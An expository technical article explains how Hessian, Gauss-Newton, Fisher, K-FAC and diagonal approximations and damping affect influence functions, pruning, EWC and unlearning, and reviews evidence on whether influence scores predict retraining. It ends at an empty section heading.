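# How far cheap Hessian approximations can be trusted in influence functions, pruning, continual learning and unlearning

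## What curvature is and how it is approximated

The Hessian, H, of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and H gives the curvature, which is how fast that slope changes as the parameters move in a given direction. Newton's method uses H to find a minimum, and several tools use it to examine or alter a network after training.

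Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example were added or removed, without retraining the model. Safety researchers use them to trace a harmful output to the training data behind it. Pruning deletes weights to make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. The scores that rank weights for deletion also help safety researchers find which weights a behaviour depends on, such as refusing dangerous requests. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks while a network learns a new one, so developers could use it to preserve safety training when they train a model further. Unlearning aims to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. Its main safety use is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, without damaging the rest of the model.

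Each of these tools needs H or its inverse. Both are too large to store for a large network, so practitioners substitute a matrix with a simpler structure. When they need the inverse, they usually add a constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it. Both choices can change the tool's result, and therefore any conclusion about a model's safety based on that result.

### The quadratic estimate of a loss change

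Let θ stand for the parameters and δ for a small change to them. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss as

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient. Training drives g towards zero, and once it is there the predicted change is simply ½ δᵀHδ. Multiplied out, this is a sum of ½ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of parameters. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ sets the cost of moving parameter i alone, and the off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ adds to the cost or subtracts from it when i and j move together. The estimate omits all terms of third order and above, so it suits small moves better than large ones such as deleting a weight outright. It also presumes that training ran to a minimum, which for large models is seldom quite true.

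A case with two parameters is enough to show the main difficulty. Take a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with half the squared error as its loss, and let the two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Its Hessian is

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Raising both weights by one, δ = (1, 1), raises the loss by ½(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9. Raising one and lowering the other, δ = (1, −1), raises it by only ½(1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1) = 0.1, because the inputs nearly coincide and the two changes nearly cancel in the output. These two directions are the eigenvectors of H, which the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalues, the stretching factors, are 1.9 and 0.1. Keeping only the diagonal of H gives an increase of 1.0 for each change, about half the true figure for (1, 1) and ten times the true figure for (1, −1).

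The inverse of H is about [[5.26, −4.74], [−4.74, 5.26]]. It has the same eigenvectors as H, with eigenvalues 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 and 1/0.1 = 10, so the direction with the smallest eigenvalue in H has the largest in the inverse.

With n parameters, H has n² entries. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill two petabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a language model with seven billion parameters has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Automatic differentiation can, however, efficiently compute the product Hv for any single vector v by differentiating the loss, taking the inner product of the gradient with v, and differentiating again. *Hessian Surgery* (2026), which works with ResNet-50, reports that this takes two backward passes and the memory of one gradient, or about five seconds for 128 images on an Apple processor.

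Iterative solvers can use these products to compute H⁻¹v, the inverse-Hessian-vector product, by applying H repeatedly until they converge. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that the solver most common in influence work can need thousands of iterations and must start again for every new vector. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, object that such methods estimate curvature from a small batch of examples, so an unlearning method that uses them protects behaviour on that batch but not on the rest of the data.

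Recent work has made exact inverse-Hessian products more practical. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes H⁻¹v exactly without storing H or its inverse, but its advantage is for deep, narrow networks, and modern networks are mostly wide. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) extends exact inverse products to foundation models. Compact approximations still have a practical advantage in studies that trace many outputs to their sources, which require processing many vectors. Once the approximation has been fitted to the whole dataset, each new vector takes only a few small matrix multiplications.

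### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The first simplification saves no space. It replaces H with a matrix that never has negative curvature. A network's loss is a composition: the parameters determine the outputs u, and the loss scores the outputs. By the chain rule the Hessian splits into two parts, which Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write in essentially this form:

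H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ∇²uᵢₖ = G + R.

Here Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, rᵢ and Cᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs, and ∇²uᵢₖ is the Hessian of the k-th output with respect to the parameters. The matrix G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which is what the Hessian would be if the network were linear in its parameters around their current values. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are, δᵀGδ is never negative. Using G in place of the Hessian drops the residual R.

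A network with two weights in succession shows what the GGN omits. Let its output be w₁w₂ and its loss ½(w₁w₂ − y)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 with target y = 0, the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 3 and −1, while the GGN has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and eigenvalues 2 and 0. The loss curves downwards along (1, −1), but the GGN gives zero curvature in that direction. If the target is y = 1 instead, the network fits it exactly, so the slope r is zero and the Hessian equals the GGN.

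*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a bound on the gap between H and G that shrinks with the residuals and vanishes when the model fits the data exactly. Hong and colleagues list two further cases in which R matters less. In networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, R is zero within each layer and can be nonzero only between layers. In very wide networks, the outputs stay nearly linear in the parameters throughout training, so R captures little curvature.

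Language models do not fit their data exactly, because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty. For them, R is small only to the extent that over- and under-predictions average out. Hong and colleagues also caution against taking the popularity of G as evidence that R is irrelevant to influence functions. Optimisation researchers prefer G largely because it is numerically stable, but the derivation of influence functions uses the full Hessian.

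### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

Most networks output a probability distribution over labels, and this gives a second route to the same matrix. The Fisher matrix is

F = average over inputs x, and over labels y drawn from the model, of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ.

The Fisher matrix F needs only first derivatives. When the parameters move by a small δ, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's old and new predictions, which is the standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) derives why F equals G for squared error and cross-entropy. With those losses, the curvature Cᵢ does not depend on the label, so averaging it over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged. Papers therefore use "Fisher" and "Gauss-Newton" interchangeably,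 which is correct for ordinary classifiers and language models.

The empirical Fisher uses the same formula but takes labels from the dataset instead of drawing them from the model. It is convenient because training already produces those gradients, but it is a different matrix. Suppose a two-class classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. For label y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is 0.9 − y, so its square is 0.01 if the label is 1 and 0.81 if the label is 0. The Fisher matrix weights these squares by the model's probabilities and gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is exactly the curvature of the cross-entropy loss at that point. The empirical Fisher gives 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the label in the dataset.

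The two agree on average if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so that class 1 occurs nine times in ten for such inputs. Kunstner and colleagues stress that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels are not drawn from the model's distribution. They also note that papers sometimes call it "the Fisher", so a reader may have to check the formula or the code to know which matrix was used. EWC is the clearest example of the harm this can cause.

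### Approximations that save space

G is as large as H, and the usual way to shrink it starts by treating each layer separately. Grouping the parameters by layer divides G into blocks, where Gₖₖ describes layer k and Gₖₗ describes the coupling between layers k and l. The block-diagonal approximation sets every coupling block to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. The discarded blocks measure how similarly two layers move the model's outputs. In the network with output w₁w₂, each weight is its own layer, and dropping the coupling changes the rows of G from (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1). G has zero curvature along (1, −1), but the approximation gives that direction the same curvature as any other.

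Some theory supports this step. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that off-diagonal blocks become small relative to diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. A language model has tens of thousands of output classes, one for each token. The proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation. It is still unknown whether the same holds for trained networks with eighty layers, as Hong and colleagues also point out.

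A single block is still enormous. A layer with d inputs and m outputs has dm weights, and its block has (dm)² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced for faster training, exploits the form of a layer's gradient. The derivative for the weight that connects input i to output j is the product aᵢgⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation coming in and gⱼ is the gradient arriving at the output. The exact entry of the block for two weights is the average of aᵢaᵢ′gⱼgⱼ′. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

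average of (aᵢaᵢ′ · gⱼgⱼ′) ≈ average of (aᵢaᵢ′) × average of (gⱼgⱼ′).

The block becomes A ⊗ S, where A is the d × d matrix of average products of activations and S is the m × m matrix of average products of gradients. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies each entry of A by the whole of S. Because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones.

The replacement is exact if activations and gradients vary independently across the data, but it can be badly wrong if they do not. Suppose there is one weight and two examples, with activation and gradient (2, 2) on one example and (0, 0) on the other. The true value is the average of a²g², which is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of g², also 2, and gives 4. If the pairs are (2, 0) and (0, 2) instead, the true value is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4. Both datasets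 have the same A and S, so more data of either kind would not correct the error. A similar error occurs in a real network when a unit is active only on a rare topic on which the model also makes its largest errors.

Martens and Grosse called the step a "major approximation" and did not expect it to be exact under any realistic set of assumptions. They derived a formula for its error from interactions among three or four activations and gradients at a time, which are zero for Gaussian variables. On a small digit classifier, the total error over the middle four layers was 2,894, compared with the formula's upper bound of 4,135, and the approximation kept the coarse pattern of the exact matrix. These results are encouraging, but the layers had only 20 units each.

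In the same experiment, the inverse of the Kronecker-factored matrix was close to zero except in the blocks for single layers and for pairs of neighbouring layers, whereas the matrix itself had large entries far from the diagonal. The block-diagonal step, which treats layers as separate, therefore approximated the inverse fairly well but the matrix itself poorly.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces its eigenvalues. In *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) take the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S and use a further pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one. These averages become the new eigenvalues. In the one-weight example there is only one direction, so EK-FAC returns the correct values, 8 and 0. With more weights, it gets the scale right along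 each of K-FAC's directions but still omits any coupling between them. If those directions differ from the true directions of curvature, EK-FAC cannot correct them. George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's result is never further from the exact block than K-FAC's, measured by the root of the summed squared differences between entries.

The diagonal approximation simplifies the Hessian the most, keeping one curvature number per weight and setting every interaction to zero. For the example matrix H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], the numbers it keeps are exact, but the curvature it gives along (1, −1) is ten times too large. K-FAC represents this matrix exactly because the coupling comes from correlated inputs, which A captures in full.

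Opinions differ on how much interactions between weights matter in large models. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) sampled weights from every layer of LLaMA3-8B, an open language model, and found that diagonal entries of an empirical estimate of the Hessian were orders of magnitude larger than off-diagonal ones. The paper uses this result to justify ignoring the interactions. The result is weaker support than it seems, because many small off-diagonal entries can add up to a large effect. If 1,001 weights each have a diagonal entry of 1 and every pair has an off-diagonal entry of 0.001, the curvature along the direction that moves all the weights by the same amount is 1 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2, twice what the diagonal alone implies. A layer of a language model has millions of weights. A random sample will also contain few pairs that share an input or output unit, which are the pairs one would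 expect to interact most strongly.

Martens and Grosse report that training took around 100 updates with methods that used non-diagonal curvature, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 with methods that used diagonal approximations. McKinney and colleagues also judge the diagonal to be often inaccurate for unlearning, because it leaves out every interaction between parameters.

Each option's appeal is clear from the storage it needs for one layer with d inputs and m outputs. In the last column, d = m = 4,096, a common size in language models.

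| Matrix kept for the layer | What it leaves out | Numbers stored | At 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block of G | Couplings to other layers | (dm)² | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| EK-FAC | Also couplings between K-FAC's directions | d² + m² + dm | 50.3 million |
| K-FAC | Also the dependence of gradients on activations | d² + m² | 33.6 million |
| Diagonal | All couplings between weights | dm | 16.8 million |

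For a square layer, the diagonal takes as much memory as the weights, K-FAC takes twice as much, and EK-FAC takes three times as much. The full block takes more than five million times as much memory as EK-FAC. McKinney and colleagues timed EK-FAC on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that running time grew roughly in proportion to model size.

Writing correct K-FAC code also takes effort. Dangel and colleagues wrote their tutorial because the method has many variants, existing software packages often leave details undocumented, and some of the team had struggled to test their own code fully. Some of the disagreement between published results may come from these implementation problems.

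### Damping

Tools that use an inverse have trouble with all of these approximations, because large networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. G therefore has many eigenvalues near zero, and dividing by them produces enormous or undefined numbers. The GGN with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), for example, has no inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry before inverting, replacing G⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹. Every eigenvalue σ becomes σ + λ, so the inverse exists for any positive λ.

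McKinney and colleagues point out that damping also penalizes an update for how far the weights move, whatever the effect on the outputs. Damping with λ = 0.1 gives the GGN just mentioned eigenvalues of 2.1 and 0.1, so its inverse multiplies anything along (1, −1) by 10. That factor comes entirely from λ, and would be 100 with λ = 0.01. How much such choices change the results of a real attribution has to be tested experimentally.

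The effect of damping also depends on the curvature approximation. Martens and Grosse found that adding λI worked reasonably well with the exact Fisher matrix, but no value of λ gave comparable updates with K-FAC. They suggest that λ must then be large enough to compensate for K-FAC's errors, and that a λ this large swamps the small eigenvalues, which describe important directions of low curvature. They instead damped A and S separately, then rescaled the resulting step using the exact Fisher matrix. The same λ can therefore have different effects in different methods, which makes published values hard to compare.

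### Multiplying by H and multiplying by its inverse

Whether an error in the approximation does harm depends on whether a tool multiplies by the matrix or by its inverse. The vector (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the two eigendirections of H. Multiplying it by H gives (1, 0.9), which is 0.95 of (1, 1) plus 0.05 of (1, −1). Multiplying it by the inverse gives (5.26, −4.74), which is 0.26 of (1, 1) plus 5 of (1, −1). The steep direction, (1, 1), outweighs the flat one, (1, −1), by 19 to 1 in the product with H, and the ratio is reversed in the product with the inverse.

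Two of the tools use H directly. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning rule from 1990, assigns each weight θ_q the saliency ½θ_q²H_qq, an estimate of how much the loss rises when that weight is set to zero and all others are left alone. EWC adds to the loss on a new task a penalty proportional to the sum of Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier task. Both use diagonal entries, which are dominated by large eigenvalues. In the example matrix, the eigenvalue 1.9 contributes 95 per cent of the diagonal entry 1. Errors in how an approximation treats flat directions therefore have little effect on these numbers. However, the diagonal still omits the interactions between weights that change together.

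Influence functions, Optimal Brain Surgeon and second-order unlearning use the inverse of the curvature matrix. The influence of a training example with gradient v on a query with gradient q is qᵀH⁻¹v, or in practice qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v. If q = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the exact score with the example matrix is −4.74, but the diagonal approximation gives 0, which would mean that the training example has no influence on the query. Wang and colleagues separated influence scores into contributions from high-curvature and low-curvature directions, and found that the low-curvature part was essential to good estimates.

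Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 pruning rule, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted one. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule's saliency as ½θ_q²/(H⁻¹)_qq. For a weight of 1 in the example, this is 0.095, against 0.5 from Optimal Brain Damage, because the second weight can compensate for nearly all of the first's removal. The difference comes entirely from the flat direction, along which one weight can replace the other with little change in the loss.

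Unlearning uses the inverse to find directions in which the parameters can move with little effect on behaviour that should be kept. McKinney and colleagues change the parameters by a multiple of G⁻¹∇L_F, where L_F is an objective that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the material in the forget set (the data whose effect they want to remove). They fit G on the retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. For a given small change in predictions on the retain set, this step suppresses the unwanted outputs the most, by moving furthest in the directions to which those predictions are least sensitive. If an approximation wrongly marks a direction as flat, the step moves the parameters a long way in that direction and damages abilities that the developer meant to keep.

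For the same reason, an approximation's closeness to H is a poor guide to the quality of its inverse. Two approximations of the example matrix, both with the correct eigenvectors, show this. The first has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.01, and the second has 1.5 and 0.1. Measured by the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, the first is off by 0.09 and the second by 0.4. But the inverse of the first gives 100 along (1, −1), where the true value is 10. The inverse of the second gives exactly 10 there, and 0.67 instead of 0.53 along (1, 1). George and colleagues caution, alongside their proof about EK-FAC, that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better product with its inverse.

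## Whether influence functions predict what retraining would do

An influence score can be wrong even when its inverse Hessian is exact, because the formula depends on assumptions about training that hold for simple linear models but not for neural networks. Researchers have therefore compared the scores with the results of retraining and found agreement ranging from nearly perfect to none.

### From one example's weight to a score

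Influence functions are a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts by asking how the trained parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly more. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Giving an example z the extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the slope is zero:

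∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, and ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. The second term is approximately εv, where v is the gradient of the example's loss at θ̂. The correction to it involves ε times Δ, a product of two small numbers, so the derivation drops it. This leaves HΔ + εv = 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹v.

Each example has weight 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by H⁻¹v/n. If q is the gradient of the loss on a test example, that loss changes by approximately

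qᵀH⁻¹v/n.

A positive score qᵀH⁻¹v means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example was helping. A negative score means the example was hurting. Some papers instead report the effect of adding weight to the example, which has the opposite sign.

The example matrix from the previous section, with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), shows that approximating the inverse can change the sign of an influence score. Let the training gradient be v = (1, 0) and the test gradient q = (0.5, 1). The exact inverse gives H⁻¹v = (5.26, −4.74), and the score is 0.5 × 5.26 − 4.74 = −2.11. The diagonal approximation is the identity, which leaves v unchanged and gives a score of +0.5. An auditor who used the diagonal approximation would therefore keep a harmful example, believing it helpful.

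The sign flips because the diagonal approximation keeps w₂ fixed. Without the example, w₁ rises. The two inputs are nearly equal, so the remaining examples keep w₁ + w₂ almost constant, and w₂ falls by nearly as much as w₁ rises. The test loss is twice as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁, so it falls, whereas the diagonal approximation predicts a rise.

The same kind of error appears with real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence scores for one test image of a 7, leaving out the inverse Hessian. Every training 7 scored as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the 7s scored as harmful.

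### Agreement in the first tests

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that H has only positive eigenvalues, and that removing one example changes the parameters very little. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three conditions. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then took the 500 images with the largest influence scores for one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

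Influence functions did worse at first on a support vector machine, another linear classifier. Its loss is made of straight lines that meet at a kink, so the second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the scores greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Koh and Liang then rounded off the kink in the influence calculation, keeping the same trained weights. This smoothed curvature predicted retraining better than the exact curvature, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes (1 means a perfect straight-line fit and 0 means no linear relationship).

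"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested one neural network, a convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian was not positive definite, so the paper added damping of 0.01. Over the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86. For several years this result was one of the few pieces of evidence that influence functions work in deep learning.

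### Failures with an exact Hessian

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether that success extended to other networks. The first tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because networks for it are small enough to compute the Hessian and its inverse exactly. Basu and colleagues trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from those weights. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared predicted and actual changes across the top sixth of the training examples. Their main measure was Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists.

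For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by a depth of eight.

These failures occurred with an exact Hessian, so approximating it did not cause them. Basu and colleagues also computed the scores with stochastic estimation, an iterative method that larger networks require, and the correlations were only marginally lower. They nonetheless list stochastic estimation as erroneous in deep networks among their findings. Its error on Iris did grow with depth, but even the exact calculation had lost most of its accuracy in the deeper networks.

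Damping may explain part of the result for the network trained without weight decay. Its Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues added 0.001 to the diagonal. Weight decay also adds a constant to the diagonal, but it is part of the training loss, so it affects the retrained network as well as the formula. Damping affects only the formula, where it causes the gradient to be multiplied by a large factor in flat directions, and nothing in retraining corresponds to that factor. Consistent with this, the predicted parameter changes were much further from the real ones without weight decay.

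For larger networks, Basu and colleagues had to use stochastic estimation. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and retrained without each of the 40 most influential images in turn. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss, with networks listed roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
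|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls with depth in most columns. Weight decay does not always improve it, and on CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 did better without it. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test image. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the correlation was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with median loss. Even for the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. For that network, the scores also predicted retraining much less well for training images with low influence than for those with the highest influence.

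In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repeats and statistical tests. But they retrained and scored only the last layer of each network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed inputs, and the theory predicts good agreement in that case at any depth. Their result therefore doesn't show whether width or depth matters when the whole network is retrained. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

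Epifano and colleagues also object to using Spearman correlation as the measure. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predictions follow the real changes in loss up to a constant factor, and in the other they deviate widely. The objection matters more to someone who needs to know how much a model would change than to someone who only wants a ranking. Because they consider the tests flawed, they conclude that there is no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, but if the tests are flawed, they can't show that influence functions are accurate either.

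### The question that the scores answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the mismatch by turning retraining into the influence formula one change at a time. Five changes are enough:

1. Retraining starts from the trained weights, θˢ, instead of from the original random weights. A network has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
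2. The objective gains the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², which keeps the new weights close to the old ones, as damping does. The difference is the proximity gap.
3. The model's own predictions replace the training labels. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so further training changes a network even if no example is missing. With its own predictions as targets, the network has nothing left to learn, and only the removal moves it. The difference is the non-convergence gap.
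4. A linear approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic one replaces the loss. The difference is the linearisation error.
5. An iterative solver finds an approximate solution to the resulting equations, which adds the solver error.

After the third change, the new weights are those that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Bae and colleagues named the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new prediction on example i is from the old one. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, D is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The PBRF therefore raises the loss on the removed example while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were.

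At θˢ, the divergence D in this objective has zero slope with respect to the outputs, so the residual R, which separates H from G, vanishes. The curvature of the first term is then exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The formula with (G + λI)⁻¹ is therefore the correct first-order answer for the PBRF, and neither G nor the damping introduces an error. K-FAC and other compact versions of G are still approximations.

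Bae and colleagues measured each gap or error as the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after the change, over 20 removals of randomly chosen examples. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, with λ = 0.001, the warm-start gap was 0.079, the non-convergence gap 0.082 and the proximity gap, which comes from damping, only 0.002. The solver error was 0.017, and the linearisation error was zero to three decimal places. The three gaps together outweighed the two errors in every neural network they tried. In a two-layer language model trained for only ten epochs (passes over the data), the non-convergence gap was the largest.

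They then compared predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of retraining on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

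With 20 removals, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to differ from zero at the 5 per cent level, so most of the correlations for real retraining are not significantly different from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is far beyond chance, though it is weaker for ranking (LeNet's Spearman correlation was 0.52). For retraining from the trained weights, Bae and colleagues' results look worse than those Basu and colleagues got with the same kind of retraining. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues removed the most influential examples, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones, most of which probably have very little effect.

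The decomposition also shows that reducing one component of the error can increase another. Stronger damping reduced the solver error and the linearisation error but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect on any component, contrary to the earlier results on Iris.

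### Randomness in the retraining

Part of the disagreement comes from retraining itself, which is a noisy standard. The clearest evidence is from Basu and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs after each removal. All correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in loss were below 0.15. When they trained the original network for two more epochs with no image removed, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Further training alone could therefore outweigh the effect of removing one image, so the experiment is weak evidence about the influence scores. Epifano and colleagues saw a related problem on MNIST, where the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests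 that the network had left the minimum it started from.

Two training runs on identical data produce different networks because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence by how removing it changes the distribution of trained networks. Under this definition, a low correlation between influence scores and single retraining runs may only mean that the change is small compared with the random variation between runs.

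Such a test can need hundreds of runs. Suppose removing an example shifts the average test loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. With 100 runs on the full dataset and 100 without the example, the standard error of the difference is √(2/100) ≈ 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the shift. With 800 runs of each kind, it is 0.05, half the shift.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran such a test with a small network on the concrete data. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over several hundred runs. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". However, the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, a method that needs more computation and tracks an example's effect through every step of training.

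They also prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence formula under certain conditions. Unrolled differentiation keeps a running estimate, r, of how sensitive the weights are to the example. On average, each training step changes r in proportion to v − Hr, so the estimate settles when Hr = v. This gives r = H⁻¹v, the influence formula. The proof requires that the step size shrinks suitably, that the weights converge to a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component along perfectly flat directions. It does not require a convex loss. Few large models train for long enough to converge to a local minimum.

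On the concrete dataset, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could still be as low as 0.62. Even on this dataset, then, the evidence that influence functions predict the average effect of retraining is indirect.

This account is an alternative to the PBRF explanation. Bae and colleagues measured distances between individual networks, so their warm-start gap includes random differences between runs that averaging would remove. They reduced the randomness by reusing the initial weights and batch order, but a small change early in training can still lead a network to a different minimum. No one knows, for any large network, how much of the gap would remain after averaging over hundreds of runs.

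Most recent studies avoid the problem by removing many examples at once, which has a larger effect relative to the noise. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a model on random subsets of the data, predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset, and compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 retrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each trained on half of the training text. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports the average LDS on CIFAR-10 over five repeats of the whole experiment, including retraining.

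The LDS tests whether scores add up correctly over large random groups, so a method can do well on it and still be wrong about a single decisive document. It also measures only the average result of training, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out. They ranked random subsets by how much removing them changed the average output, and again by how much it changed the variance between runs. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8 per cent on the concrete data and 11 per cent on MNIST, about what chance would produce. Data that harms a few training runs and doesn't affect the rest could therefore rank low on average influence.

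Scores from K-FAC can also get the size of the predicted change wrong by a large constant factor, even when they rank examples well. This error does not show up in the LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct it without retraining. They multiply training gradients by the exact Hessian, then by the approximate inverse, and choose the constant that best scales the result back to the original gradients.

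### What auditors can use the scores for

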